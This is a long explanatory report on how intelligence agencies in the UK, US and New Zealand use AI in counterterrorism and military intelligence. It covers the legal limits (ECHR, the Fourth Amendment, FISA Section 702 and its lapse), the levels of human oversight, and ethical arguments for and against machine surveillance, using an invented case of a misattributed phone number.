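# Human Oversight and Legal Limits on AI in Counterterrorism and Military Intelligence

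## How intelligence agencies use AI, and the law they work under

Intelligence agencies gather information that other people are trying to keep private, and pass it to those who can act on it, such as ministers, police forces and military commanders. Much of the work has always been sorting, because an agency that intercepts communications holds far more of them than its staff could read. Software has long helped to filter them. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here software that has learned from examples to recognise, match, rank or write things, now does more of the filtering and some of the interpreting. This process may lead to an arrest or, in war, an air strike.

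Governments usually respond to concerns about intelligence agencies' use of AI by promising human oversight, meaning that people will monitor how an agency uses a system and will be able to stop or correct it. This oversight can differ considerably depending on who those people are, what stage of the work they see and which body of law binds them.

Textbooks describe the work as an intelligence cycle. In the version that Malachinski, writing for the analysis group London Politica, takes from the US scholar Mark Lowenthal, agencies collect data, process and analyse it, produce and disseminate intelligence, and then receive feedback. Malachinski expected AI to affect processing and analysis most. Two further stages matter for the law: tasking, when an agency is told what to look for, and the action that someone takes at the end.

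### One phone number through the cycle

The following case is invented. A government's list of intelligence priorities includes attack planning by a particular armed group. On that basis, a signals intelligence agency (one that intercepts communications) collects calls on a route between two countries. In one call, a man reads out a mobile number and says its user has hired the van.

Speech-recognition software turns the call's audio into text, translation software puts the text into English, and a classifier, which sorts items into categories, marks it as worth an analyst's time, all without anyone at the agency hearing the call. The classifier scores each item on how closely it resembles examples that people labelled earlier, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Someone at the agency has to choose the threshold. If it is low, analysts have to read too many irrelevant calls,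 such as ones about moving house, and if it is high, some real plots go unread.

The phone number is now a selector, an identifier that picks out one person's communications, and the next step is to find out who that person is. This takes entity resolution, which means matching records from different sources to one person. In the classic method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, software compares two records field by field. It weights each agreement by how often that field agrees when the records belong to the same person, divided by how often it agrees when they do not. If phone numbers agree in 90 per cent of true pairs and in one in a million false ones, the ratio is 900,000. For month of birth, it is closer to 12. The software finds the number on an airline booking that a Daniel Marsh made two years ago, gives the match a high score and merges the records. But phone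 companies reissue old numbers, and the company gave this one to a new customer last spring, so the software has attached the wrong name to a real plot.

Link analysis draws each phone as a point and each contact between phones as a line, then picks out the points that connect many others. If the user of the number has 50 contacts and each of them has 50 more, up to 2,500 people are two steps away. In this example, one of the best-connected points is a taxi firm.

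An analyst then gives the messages sent from the number to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise and draw inferences from documents. Unlike a keyword search, an LLM can find a plan that nobody put in plain words. But it returns an interpretation instead of the messages themselves, which a keyword search would return, and that interpretation can leave out the joke that explains the messages or add something no one wrote. Finally, a decision-support system combines the results, ranks Marsh against other suspects and recommends an action, leaving the formal decision to a person. The US military's Maven is a decision-support system.

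Errors accumulate from step to step. If each of four steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 81 per cent of the time. The finished report may still name the user of the phone without qualification. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which works on assessments for government, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The study drew on seven months of research across UK agencies and departments to work out how to present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers without losing rigour or transparency.

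The consequences of having the wrong name depend on the action. Police making an arrest go to Marsh's address. A strike needs only the phone's position, so it endangers whoever is carrying the phone rather than Marsh.

### Which law applies

Three kinds of agency could run the software in this case. Security services and police, in the UK chiefly MI5, handle domestic counterterrorism. Foreign intelligence agencies include MI6, which runs human sources abroad, and GCHQ. Military intelligence agencies support the armed forces. Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, described a UK organisation of nearly 4,000 people who work alongside British forces wherever they deploy.

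Human rights law sets the main limits on MI5. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and any interference by the state must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Legality requires a basis in published law that is clear enough for people to foresee roughly when the state may use the power. Necessity requires a pressing need, not just a chance that the data will be useful. Proportionality requires that the intrusion not outweigh the aim, and courts commonly consider whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. Reading the messages from the van-hirer's phone would easily meet these requirements, but reading those of 2,500 people two steps away almost certainly would not.

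The hard case is when an agency runs software over all 2,500 and reads only what the software flags. The about:intel commentary *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* starts from the European Court of Human Rights' view that automatic collection and storage already affects privacy, and argues that algorithmic analysis going beyond a keyword search must affect it more. UK agencies have to make this judgement in practice, and Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied the intrusion that automated analysis causes when agencies already hold the data lawfully. Privacy International (2025), a London campaign group, argued in a submission to the UN's expert on counterterrorism and human rights that in some cases nothing can adequately reduce the risks.

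In the United States, the main legal limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that surveillance for domestic security requires a judge's warrant, but left open whether surveillance of foreign powers and their agents does. In 1990 it declined to apply the amendment to a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico. An American therefore has protections that a foreigner abroad lacks. Problems arise when agencies targeting foreigners also collect Americans' messages, and Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that LLMs erode the rules meant for that situation. European courts have given foreigners more protection. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the Basic Law's guarantee of telecommunications privacy protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance, and in 2023 the European Court of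 Human Rights applied the Convention to people outside the UK whose communications British agencies had intercepted inside it.

If the phone is in a country where the state is fighting the armed group, the law of armed conflict governs the strike. Attackers may target only military objectives, fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and, in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. Whether hiring a van counts as direct participation is a legal judgement that a match score cannot settle. Proportionality also has a different meaning in armed conflict. It bans an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows lethal force only where absolutely necessary, for instance to stop an imminent killing, so a planned strike on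 the same phone in a country at peace would almost always be unlawful.

The agencies work together. Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, said in a May 2026 lecture that GCHQ moves "seamlessly" with MI5 and MI6 and works ever more closely with the armed forces to "fuse capabilities". ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) has the full text. Jones called homeland defence one of his top priorities. A transcript that one agency collected under a foreign intelligence power can reach a police officer or a targeting team, who work under different rules.

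These bodies of law mostly regulate what an agency does to people, whatever tool it uses. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security notes in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) that the country's intelligence statute does not expressly address AI. An agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data, but it needs a warrant to use AI to assist covert surveillance in a private place. The warrant authorises the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such".

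British law is similar. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed, with conditions, a lighter regime for bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Whether a dataset qualifies depends on its contents, but much of what AI adds comes from combining datasets, which can make ordinary records, such as an airline booking and a van hire, revealing.

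### Three levels of oversight

The human reviewer accepts or rejects a single output, like the analyst who confirms that the number belongs to Marsh. Above the reviewer, a commander or manager decides how the agency uses the system, including which data go in, what threshold to set and how long a reviewer gets for each case. An oversight body is a court, commissioner, inspector or parliamentary committee outside the agency that authorises or examines its work. Each could have caught the reissued number. The analyst could have asked the phone company when the current contract began, and a manager could have made that question compulsory. An inspector could have checked a hundred old matches to find out how often analysts failed to ask it.

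Official promises often use two phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot take the next step without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Suppose software proposes Marsh for a watch list. An analyst in the loop must approve his name before it is added, while an analyst on the loop has to remove it after the software has added it. Both phrases describe a person's place in a process, but neither guarantees that the person has the time or information to disagree.

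Horsley's review is an example of an outside body examining the other two levels. He found that neither New Zealand agency had let AI make decisions or relied on AI outputs to make them. They used AI to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or messy data for human analysis. The agencies had set up an expert group to write a risk framework and build a central register of systems. He also found that guidance was scattered across their document systems and that their records could have described the risks better.

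Horsley examined classified material, so his findings carry more weight than outside commentary. He is more tentative about whether staff check the AI's output, writing of his "impression" that both agencies understand the need to do so, and his public summary gives no figures on how often reviewers catch mistakes. Triage also needs closer scrutiny than the phrase "no AI decision-making" suggests, because software that sorts calls for human attention determines, in practice, which ones nobody will read, and reviewers cannot correct errors in calls they never see.

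### The public record in the UK

The firmest evidence about British use of AI comes from the heads of the agencies. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025), MI5's director general, gave two examples. His teams automatically search images they have collected for one showing a gun, and they search large volumes of messages between suspects for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot. The first is a standard task for a classifier. The second might involve an LLM or an older technique, but McCallum did not specify. Keast-Butler said that GCHQ was embedding frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, deeper into its operations to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks". According to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called the agency an early adopter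 in a speech on 5 December 2026 and urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. Her advice was for companies and does not show how MI6 makes its own decisions.

The speakers chose these successes and gave no error rates for them. Outsiders cannot request error rates under freedom of information law, which does not cover the agencies.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, uses leaks, procurement requests, policy documents and speeches to try to fill the gaps. Some of this evidence is direct. In 2024 the then heads of MI6 and the CIA said their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and pick out key information, and were training it to "red team" their own operations, meaning to attack them as a test. Other evidence shows capacity more than use. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment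 Fund a further £330 million over four years for technologies that, in the group's words, "may include AI". In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services would host data for the agencies.

Privacy International thinks it likely that the agencies use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. These are the most worrying uses, but they are inferences. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* explains that the group inferred them from what police forces do and extrapolated from other countries. Its report of the same month adds that some assumptions rest on what AI tools can do. Mapping relationships is the safest of these guesses, since link analysis long predates current AI. Neither McCallum nor Keast-Butler mentioned predicting people's movements or mood.

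The group's largest claim is that AI may shift agencies from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones. McCallum's example of messages between suspects fits the older approach, while Keast-Butler's haystacks are closer to the newer one. GCHQ had earlier commissioned a study of AI from RUSI, a defence think tank. ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report* relates that in the study, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva saw uses for AI in intelligence analysis, cyber security and office administration, but warned that it could not replace human judgement.

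Intelligence agencies were searching for unknown people before they had current AI. Documents described by The Intercept (2016) show that GCHQ had been obtaining bulk datasets since 1998 and MI5 since 2005, partly to identify "unknown individuals who surface in the course of investigations". A 2010 MI6 policy paper recorded that there was "no external oversight" of the agency's bulk data operations, but that this was under review. Agencies already had the data and wanted to search it for unknown people, but they had too few staff to read it, a shortage that AI largely removes.

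## Ethical reasons for limiting surveillance by machines

An agency that has the means to have software read all the data it holds must still decide whether it should. The legal tests of necessity and proportionality have close counterparts in moral philosophy, and the moral tests apply even to uses of AI that no statute mentions.

### Just intelligence theory

Much of the philosophical writing on espionage adapts just war theory, the tradition that sets conditions for starting and fighting a war. Michael Quinlan, formerly the top civil servant at the UK Ministry of Defence, sketched a theory of "just intelligence" in 2007, and Ross Bellaby of the University of Sheffield has since developed it at length. Bellaby argues that spying, like violence, needs a justification because it harms people's vital interests, such as privacy and autonomy, even if they never find out.

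Surveillance must have a just cause, meaning a threat serious enough to warrant the harm. A legitimate authority must approve the operation, so an analyst cannot start one out of curiosity. Necessity requires that no less harmful method would work. Proportionality requires the expected benefit to outweigh the harm to everyone affected, including bystanders. Discrimination requires the agency to distinguish people who have made themselves legitimate targets from everyone else. In the hypothetical case of the hired van, reading the taxi firm's messages would fail the discrimination requirement because the firm only answered a phone call, which does not make it a legitimate target.

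War is an awkward model for intelligence work because an agency often spies to find out whether a threat exists, so it cannot always show a just cause in advance. A government that fights back against an attack usually knows who attacked it. The scholars Adam Diderichsen and Kira Vrist Rønn argued in 2017 that just war theory is an inadequate basis for intelligence ethics, and proposed one built on consent.

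Bellaby (2026), in *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI*, keeps a link to the ethics of force but makes permission a matter of degree. He grades the harm an AI tool does and matches each grade to the threat that would justify it. The justification is stronger when the threat is larger or closer, the evidence is better, or the target is more liable, meaning responsible for the threat in a way that weakens their claim to be left alone. The framework rests on anticipatory self-defence, which permits force against an attack that has not yet landed. The traditional legal formula for it, from a dispute over the burning of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, covers only instant and overwhelming threats. Agencies work months or years before a threat reaches that point, so a sliding scale suits them better than a single high threshold.

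In a second article from the same year, in *AI & Society*, Bellaby applies the scale to each stage of the intelligence cycle, because collection, processing, analysis and the final action each deepen the intrusion. By this reasoning, evidence that justified recording the call about the van would not automatically justify mapping the 2,500 people two steps from the phone, and it would be an even weaker justification for having an LLM guess what each of them believes.

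The scale is more useful for ranking cases than for deciding them. Someone still has to judge how much a nearer threat makes up for weaker evidence, and the two have no common unit. An agency also can act only on evidence of liability, which can be wrong. Daniel Marsh is not liable for anything, but his file indicates that he is because the software attached his name to somebody else's phone.

AI surveillance has the most difficulty meeting the condition of discrimination, which requires agencies to distinguish suspects from everyone else. Software that scans everyone's calls to find one plotter makes that distinction only after the scan. This is an objection only if the scan itself harms people, but if it does, almost all of those harmed are people the agency had no reason to suspect.

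### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Posner (2005), a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not a sentient being. He was writing five days after the *New York Times* revealed, in December 2005, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring Americans' international communications without warrants. Because there is so much data, he wrote, computers first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers of possible intelligence value, which keeps most of it from ever reaching an intelligence officer. He saw only one valid reason to forbid officers from reading the rest, the fear that officials would use it to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He thought that unlikely because the American government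 leaks too much to hide such a scandal for long.

US officials have made a similar distinction. A Defense Department rule quoted in Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* counts electronic data as "collected" only once someone or something has processed it into intelligible form. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's holdings to a library in which very few of the books are ever read. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who runs the blog, replied that by the official definition, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only the ones he has opened.

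Posner is right about a filter that checks a message for a phone number, doesn't find it and deletes the message at once, because nobody has learned anything about the sender. The philosopher Kevin Macnish has defended a version of this point, arguing that people lose privacy when someone accesses their information, not when they merely lose control of it. But he also accepts that mass collection can do other kinds of harm, and most replies to Posner concern those harms.

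Daniel Solove, a law professor, answered the same day in a post now on the TeachPrivacy blog. He wrote that Posner's reasoning would let the government put cameras in every home so long as only computers watched. Solove said that Posner had ignored the power this would give the government, the scope for abuse and the effect on free speech. He also pointed to a 2004 judgment in which Posner had held that disclosing medical records would invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify them. That judgment is limited evidence against Posner's view of machine surveillance, because people were going to read those records. It shows that he thought patients could lose privacy without being identified, but not that they could lose it without anyone reading their records.

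The chilling effect of surveillance on speech depends more on what people believe about the surveillance than on what happens to their data, so surveillance that stays secret has no such effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen sharply after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA in June 2013. His data could not show whether readers feared an analyst or an algorithm. The effect might be smaller if people trusted a promise that only machines would look, but people who avoid a subject for fear of being flagged are worse off whether or not anyone would have read their file.

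Inference is a harder problem for Posner because the computers he described searched for identifiers already in the data, whereas current software can infer facts about a person that appear in none of the records. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, argues that cross-referencing databases can expose someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation even if the person disclosed it in none of them. It can also identify people in anonymous data. When Netflix released viewing records without names, researchers identified some of the viewers by comparing the records with public film reviews. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, argues that a more intelligent eavesdropper, human or machine, picks up more and subtler information, and that what matters to the person overheard is how much of it the eavesdropper flags or keeps. By that measure, an LLM is closer to a human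 reader than to the keyword filters of 2005.

Bellaby extends the argument to material that people have posted publicly. He says people treat a social media page as a walled garden for their friends, so an agency that harvests it needs their informed consent. This is too strict, because an agency could hardly obtain a suspect's consent without alerting him, and the requirement would forbid even a targeted search that met every condition of just intelligence theory. The point about inference still holds even without a consent requirement, because a person who posts holiday photographs has not agreed to let a government infer their religion from the pictures.

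The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A searchable profile of every resident gives officials this kind of power over people whose files they have not opened, and the next government inherits that power. Leaks, which Posner relies on, are a weak protection. The NSA's court-approved bulk collection of Americans' phone records began in 2006, and the government did not acknowledge it until Snowden's disclosures seven years later. That does not prove political misuse, but it shows that a programme affecting most of the country could remain officially secret for years.

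British judges have taken a view closer to Posner's. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) describes a 2020 case on police facial recognition in which the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one passer-by does not become weightier because it also falls on others. Critics reply that scanning a crowd puts a population under surveillance, and that a court misses this harm if it considers each face separately. The court has the stronger argument when the software deletes every unmatched face, but the critics do once it keeps the faces and links them to other records.

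### What labour costs used to prevent

For most of history, a state that wanted to watch someone had to pay people to do it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no cost figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

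One estimate puts an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes about five agents in separate cars and costs $275 an hour, including running costs. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and the service costs $40 a month.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, five agents | $275.00 | $184,800 |
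| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use at the time of the ruling. Tailing that many people in person would have taken 15,000 agents at any one moment, more than the bureau employed.

Bankston and Soltani drew on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea of "structural" privacy rights, which people enjoy only because violating them is expensive. They argued that when technology removes the expense, the law should protect privacy instead. Their rule of thumb was that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance costs without it. This fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which allowed beepers in the 1980s but objected to GPS. They admitted that the figure of ten was somewhat arbitrary.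 They also compared GPS with the previous generation of technology, and by that method two successive fivefold savings would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without breaking the rule.

Their figures cover the cost of obtaining a location but not the cost of reviewing it. In 2014 the cost of review still limited surveillance, because somebody had to make sense of the data. AI lowers that cost too. Suppose an analyst on $50 an hour takes 20 minutes to read the transcript of an hour's conversation. That costs about $17. The transcript runs to roughly 12,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, processing it with a model costs just over a cent, about 1,400 times less.

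Both costs have fallen together in vehicle tracking. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, the US company Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month into one searchable database, and its software sends matches to armed officers within seconds. Posner anticipated something like this in a 2007 judgment quoted by Bankston and Soltani. He declined to assume that tracking every car would be constitutional just because it was an efficient alternative to hiring 10 million more police officers.

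Bankston and Soltani wanted constitutional limits to replace the limit that expense once placed on surveillance, which in practice usually means requiring a warrant. An official has to write the application and a judge has to read it, but if one warrant covers a million people, the labour per person is again close to nothing. A cap on how many people an agency may profile in a year would come closer to the old limit. So would a rule that an analyst must read the original messages before anyone acts on a flag, though this rule would weaken once managers started to cut the time allowed for reading.

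The expense of surveillance was never a fair safeguard. It protected plotters along with everyone else, and a government willing to pay could ignore it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million.

### The case for wider use

A shortage of analysts can also lead to deaths. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The public inquiry found in 2023 that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity that might have prevented the attack, because an officer did not act quickly enough on intelligence MI5 already had. Software that ranked incoming reports by urgency might have helped. An agency that had such software but did not use it, in order to protect privacy, would have to explain that choice to the victims' families.

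Posner argued that preventing attacks requires a wider search for information than solving crimes does. The clues may be scattered around the world in tiny pieces, and some will be in the emails or bank records of innocent people, such as a terrorist's neighbours, who do not know what they have seen. No analyst could assemble them by hand. Research cited by Janjeva and colleagues found that analysts consider missing a threat the worst kind of error, and that they tolerate more false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high.

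Machines may also protect privacy. If officers have to find one traveller among 10,000, they can question everyone or follow their hunches, which may be prejudiced. A filter that picks out 50 people leaves 9,950 alone, which is a gain if the filter works better than the hunches. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies consider systems that intrude more at first in order to intrude less later, though they add that someone would first have to develop a way to measure the reduction.

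Competition with rival states gives agencies another reason to use AI. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, note that agencies see AI as a key technology for keeping an edge over adversaries. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, which GCHQ commissioned, warned that the most capable hostile states are probably developing offensive AI and are "not bound by an equivalent legal framework". A country that limited its own use of AI on principle could be unable to detect their operations.

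These arguments do not all support the same policy. The Manchester case supports sorting existing intelligence better, since the failure came after collection. RUSI's examples of the threat include faked video and malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. Defending against those requires AI that examines networks and images, but does not obviously require profiles of a country's own residents. The argument from lives saved is the most powerful, but it sets no limit on surveillance, because one more camera or database will nearly always have some chance of preventing something. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied to an advocate of ubiquitous cameras by proposing one pointed at the advocate's own home, which would deter burglars but also let officials note when his children left for school.

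### Bans and balancing

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson describes a debate over police technology divided between trusting the police, banning the tools and regulating them. He proposes designing the rules as if a tyrant were going to hold the power. Few people outside the agencies propose trust alone, so the main disagreement is between bans and case-by-case balancing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, takes both positions, depending on the tool. In comments to a federal oversight board on AI in counterterrorism, EPIC (2024) said that nobody should use facial recognition for surveillance and that other AI needs a robust framework of safeguards.

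Suppose a reliable foreign agency warns that someone will attack a railway station in Birmingham within 48 hours, but it doesn't know the attacker's name, description or phone number. MI5 could use software to analyse a week of phone and travel records for everyone who has been near the city's stations, perhaps a million people.

On Bellaby's scale the threat is large and close, and there is good evidence that it exists. The difficulty is liability, which only a handful of the million people have. The four-part test that UK courts use for interference with rights is also a useful moral checklist here. The aim must be important enough, which it plainly is. The measure must have a rational connection to the aim, so MI5 needs a pattern to look for, such as phones first switched on that week that have called a known member of an armed group. An instruction to find anyone suspicious would fail.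 There must be no less intrusive measure available, which is a reason to try the records from the stations themselves first. Finally, the measure must strike a fair balance between individuals and the community. Janjeva and colleagues report the view that an imminent attack may justify an error-prone technique that a long investigation would not. A search on these terms seems justified if MI5 deletes the unmatched records when the 48 hours are up.

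A complete ban on automated searches of innocent people's records would rule this out however many lives were at risk, which is a serious drawback. A ban on facial recognition alone would hinder MI5 less than one might expect, because at the outset MI5 doesn't know whose face to look for and could only compare the crowds with photographs of people it already suspected.

Still, emergencies expose the weaknesses of balancing harms. The public will blame the officials weighing the harms if the bomb goes off, and the million people in the records cannot argue their side because they do not know about the search. Even without that pressure, experts may not be neutral. Janjeva and colleagues cite a study in which legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to influence whether they judged a measure proportionate. The example also assumes somebody has kept a week of everyone's records. If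 MI5 has to hold them itself in case such a warning arrives, a two-day emergency has justified permanent collection. Leaving the records with phone and rail companies until a warning comes would partly avoid this problem.

Suppose the warning adds that the attacker recently converted to a particular religion. Software could guess the religion of everyone in the records. Officials weighing the harms that night would probably allow it, because the guesses would have some relevance to the search, the threat would be extremely serious, and there would be little time to look for alternatives. The result would be an error-filled list of a religious minority that someone could keep after the 48 hours were over. An advance ban on inferring religion across a population would prevent this, but it might one day block a search that would have worked.

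## Legal authority to intercept and buy data

Agencies get data mainly by intercepting the communications of people they have chosen, collecting traffic in bulk to search later, or buying data from companies. They may need a judge's approval to intercept communications but only a signed contract to buy data.

### Targeted interception

The strictest American rule is in Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978. The attorney general approves an application, which then goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A judge there hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power (which includes a terrorist group) or its agent and is using the phone or account in question.

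The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it rejected one from the FBI because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power was using each place it wanted to monitor. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the case. US agencies had 606 targets under probable-cause orders in 2025, of whom 49 were "US persons", which includes citizens and permanent residents. In the UK, a minister issues a targeted interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve it.

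AI changes little about this test, although a model's output could become part of the evidence for probable cause. A judge might find it hard to tell how reliable that output was, with no opposing lawyer to question it.

Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets the government require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. The agencies choose the targets. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court certifications describing categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, along with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching the collected communications. The court checks these documents against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and considers how well the agencies followed the earlier rules.

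Staff at the NSA or the FBI then pick the targets. For each selector, they must write down facts indicating that its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. The foreigner need not have done anything wrong. Justice Department lawyers later review every NSA decision. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The 2025 total was about 577 times the number of targets under probable-cause orders.

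ODNI states that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, and this is correct in the sense that every selector needs its own justification. But the agencies also receive messages that other people send to a target. Suppose the man who hired the van in the earlier example is a foreigner living abroad and has a cousin in Ohio. The NSA could collect his messages without a warrant and would also get the cousin's replies. Officials call this incidental collection. Agencies are not allowed to target the cousin, but the FBI may search the collected messages for the cousin's name, also without a warrant. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it holds.

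Patel warns that AI-assisted targeting could greatly increase the number of foreign targets, and with it the number of Americans whose messages the NSA collects. ODNI's figures would show the increase in targets, but the increase in Americans affected might stay hidden because Congress has let the NSA avoid counting them. More targets would also leave the Justice Department less time to review each one. Reviewing 350,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 29,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 lawyers. If software produced ten times as many targets, each with a fluent written justification, the same lawyers would have 30 seconds for each one. Congress has not legislated on AI in the programme, and anything the court has decided about it is classified.

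### The lapse of Section 702 and the warrant dispute

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court authorisations in force until they expire. The court approved a one-year certification in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) puts the fine for refusing at $250,000 a day. In 2008 the court enforced a similar clause against a provider after an earlier surveillance law expired.

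Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target. It could not get these orders for most current targets, since many are not agents of a foreign power. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An executive order might preserve some surveillance without the court's involvement, but it could not easily replace the statutory power to compel American companies to cooperate.

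Before the lapse, lawmakers were moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick. Jay Clayton has since become director.

In November, Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".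 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, hopes it will. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never felt so close. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November negotiators had still not decided whether the defence bill would include an extension.

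The main dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about an American. Supporters of a warrant say that collecting a foreigner's messages may be lawful, but looking through them for information about an American is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 2019, in the terrorism case of Agron Hasbajrami. In December 2024, a district judge ruled that searches in the case had needed a warrant but let the evidence stand. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the surveillance court has rejected the argument.

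Supporters also point to the FBI's record. The surveillance court once called the bureau's violations "persistent and widespread". The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for a warrant, lists improper searches for information about members of Congress, journalists, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and tens of thousands of protesters.

Opponents reply that Congress has already fixed the problem. Himes's office (2026) counts 56 reforms in 2024 and reports "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since. The FBI made 119,383 searches for US persons in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that 98.5 per cent complied with the latest rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. If that rate held for all the searches in 2025, about 110 broke the rules. The staff also worried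 that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. A warrant rule could make them more reluctant. An agent often searches to find out whether an American is a plotter, a victim or neither, and may not have probable cause until after the search.

The government's best-known statistic is that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This measures the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which would continue under a warrant rule, so it has little bearing on this dispute. The fall in searches supports both sides' arguments. It suggests that the internal controls work, but also means that a warrant rule would now affect a few thousand searches a year instead of more than 100,000. Exceptions for emergencies, and for victims who consent, would reduce the number further.

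*Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, describes a compromise Senate bill that would have required regular inspector general reviews and an FBI lawyer's approval for searches. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, whose sponsors include Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee, goes further. Its 2023 version would have required a warrant to search for Americans or to buy their data. Restore the Fourth (2026), a campaign group, lists provisions in the current version that would change who can sue over surveillance and bar surveillance of Americans under any authority except FISA. Another provision would address a 2024 amendment that extended Section 702 to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants.

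Patel supports the bill but thinks Congress must also require agencies to prove that their rules on keeping data, masking names and running searches still work when they use LLMs. None of the proposed warrant rules would protect foreigners abroad.

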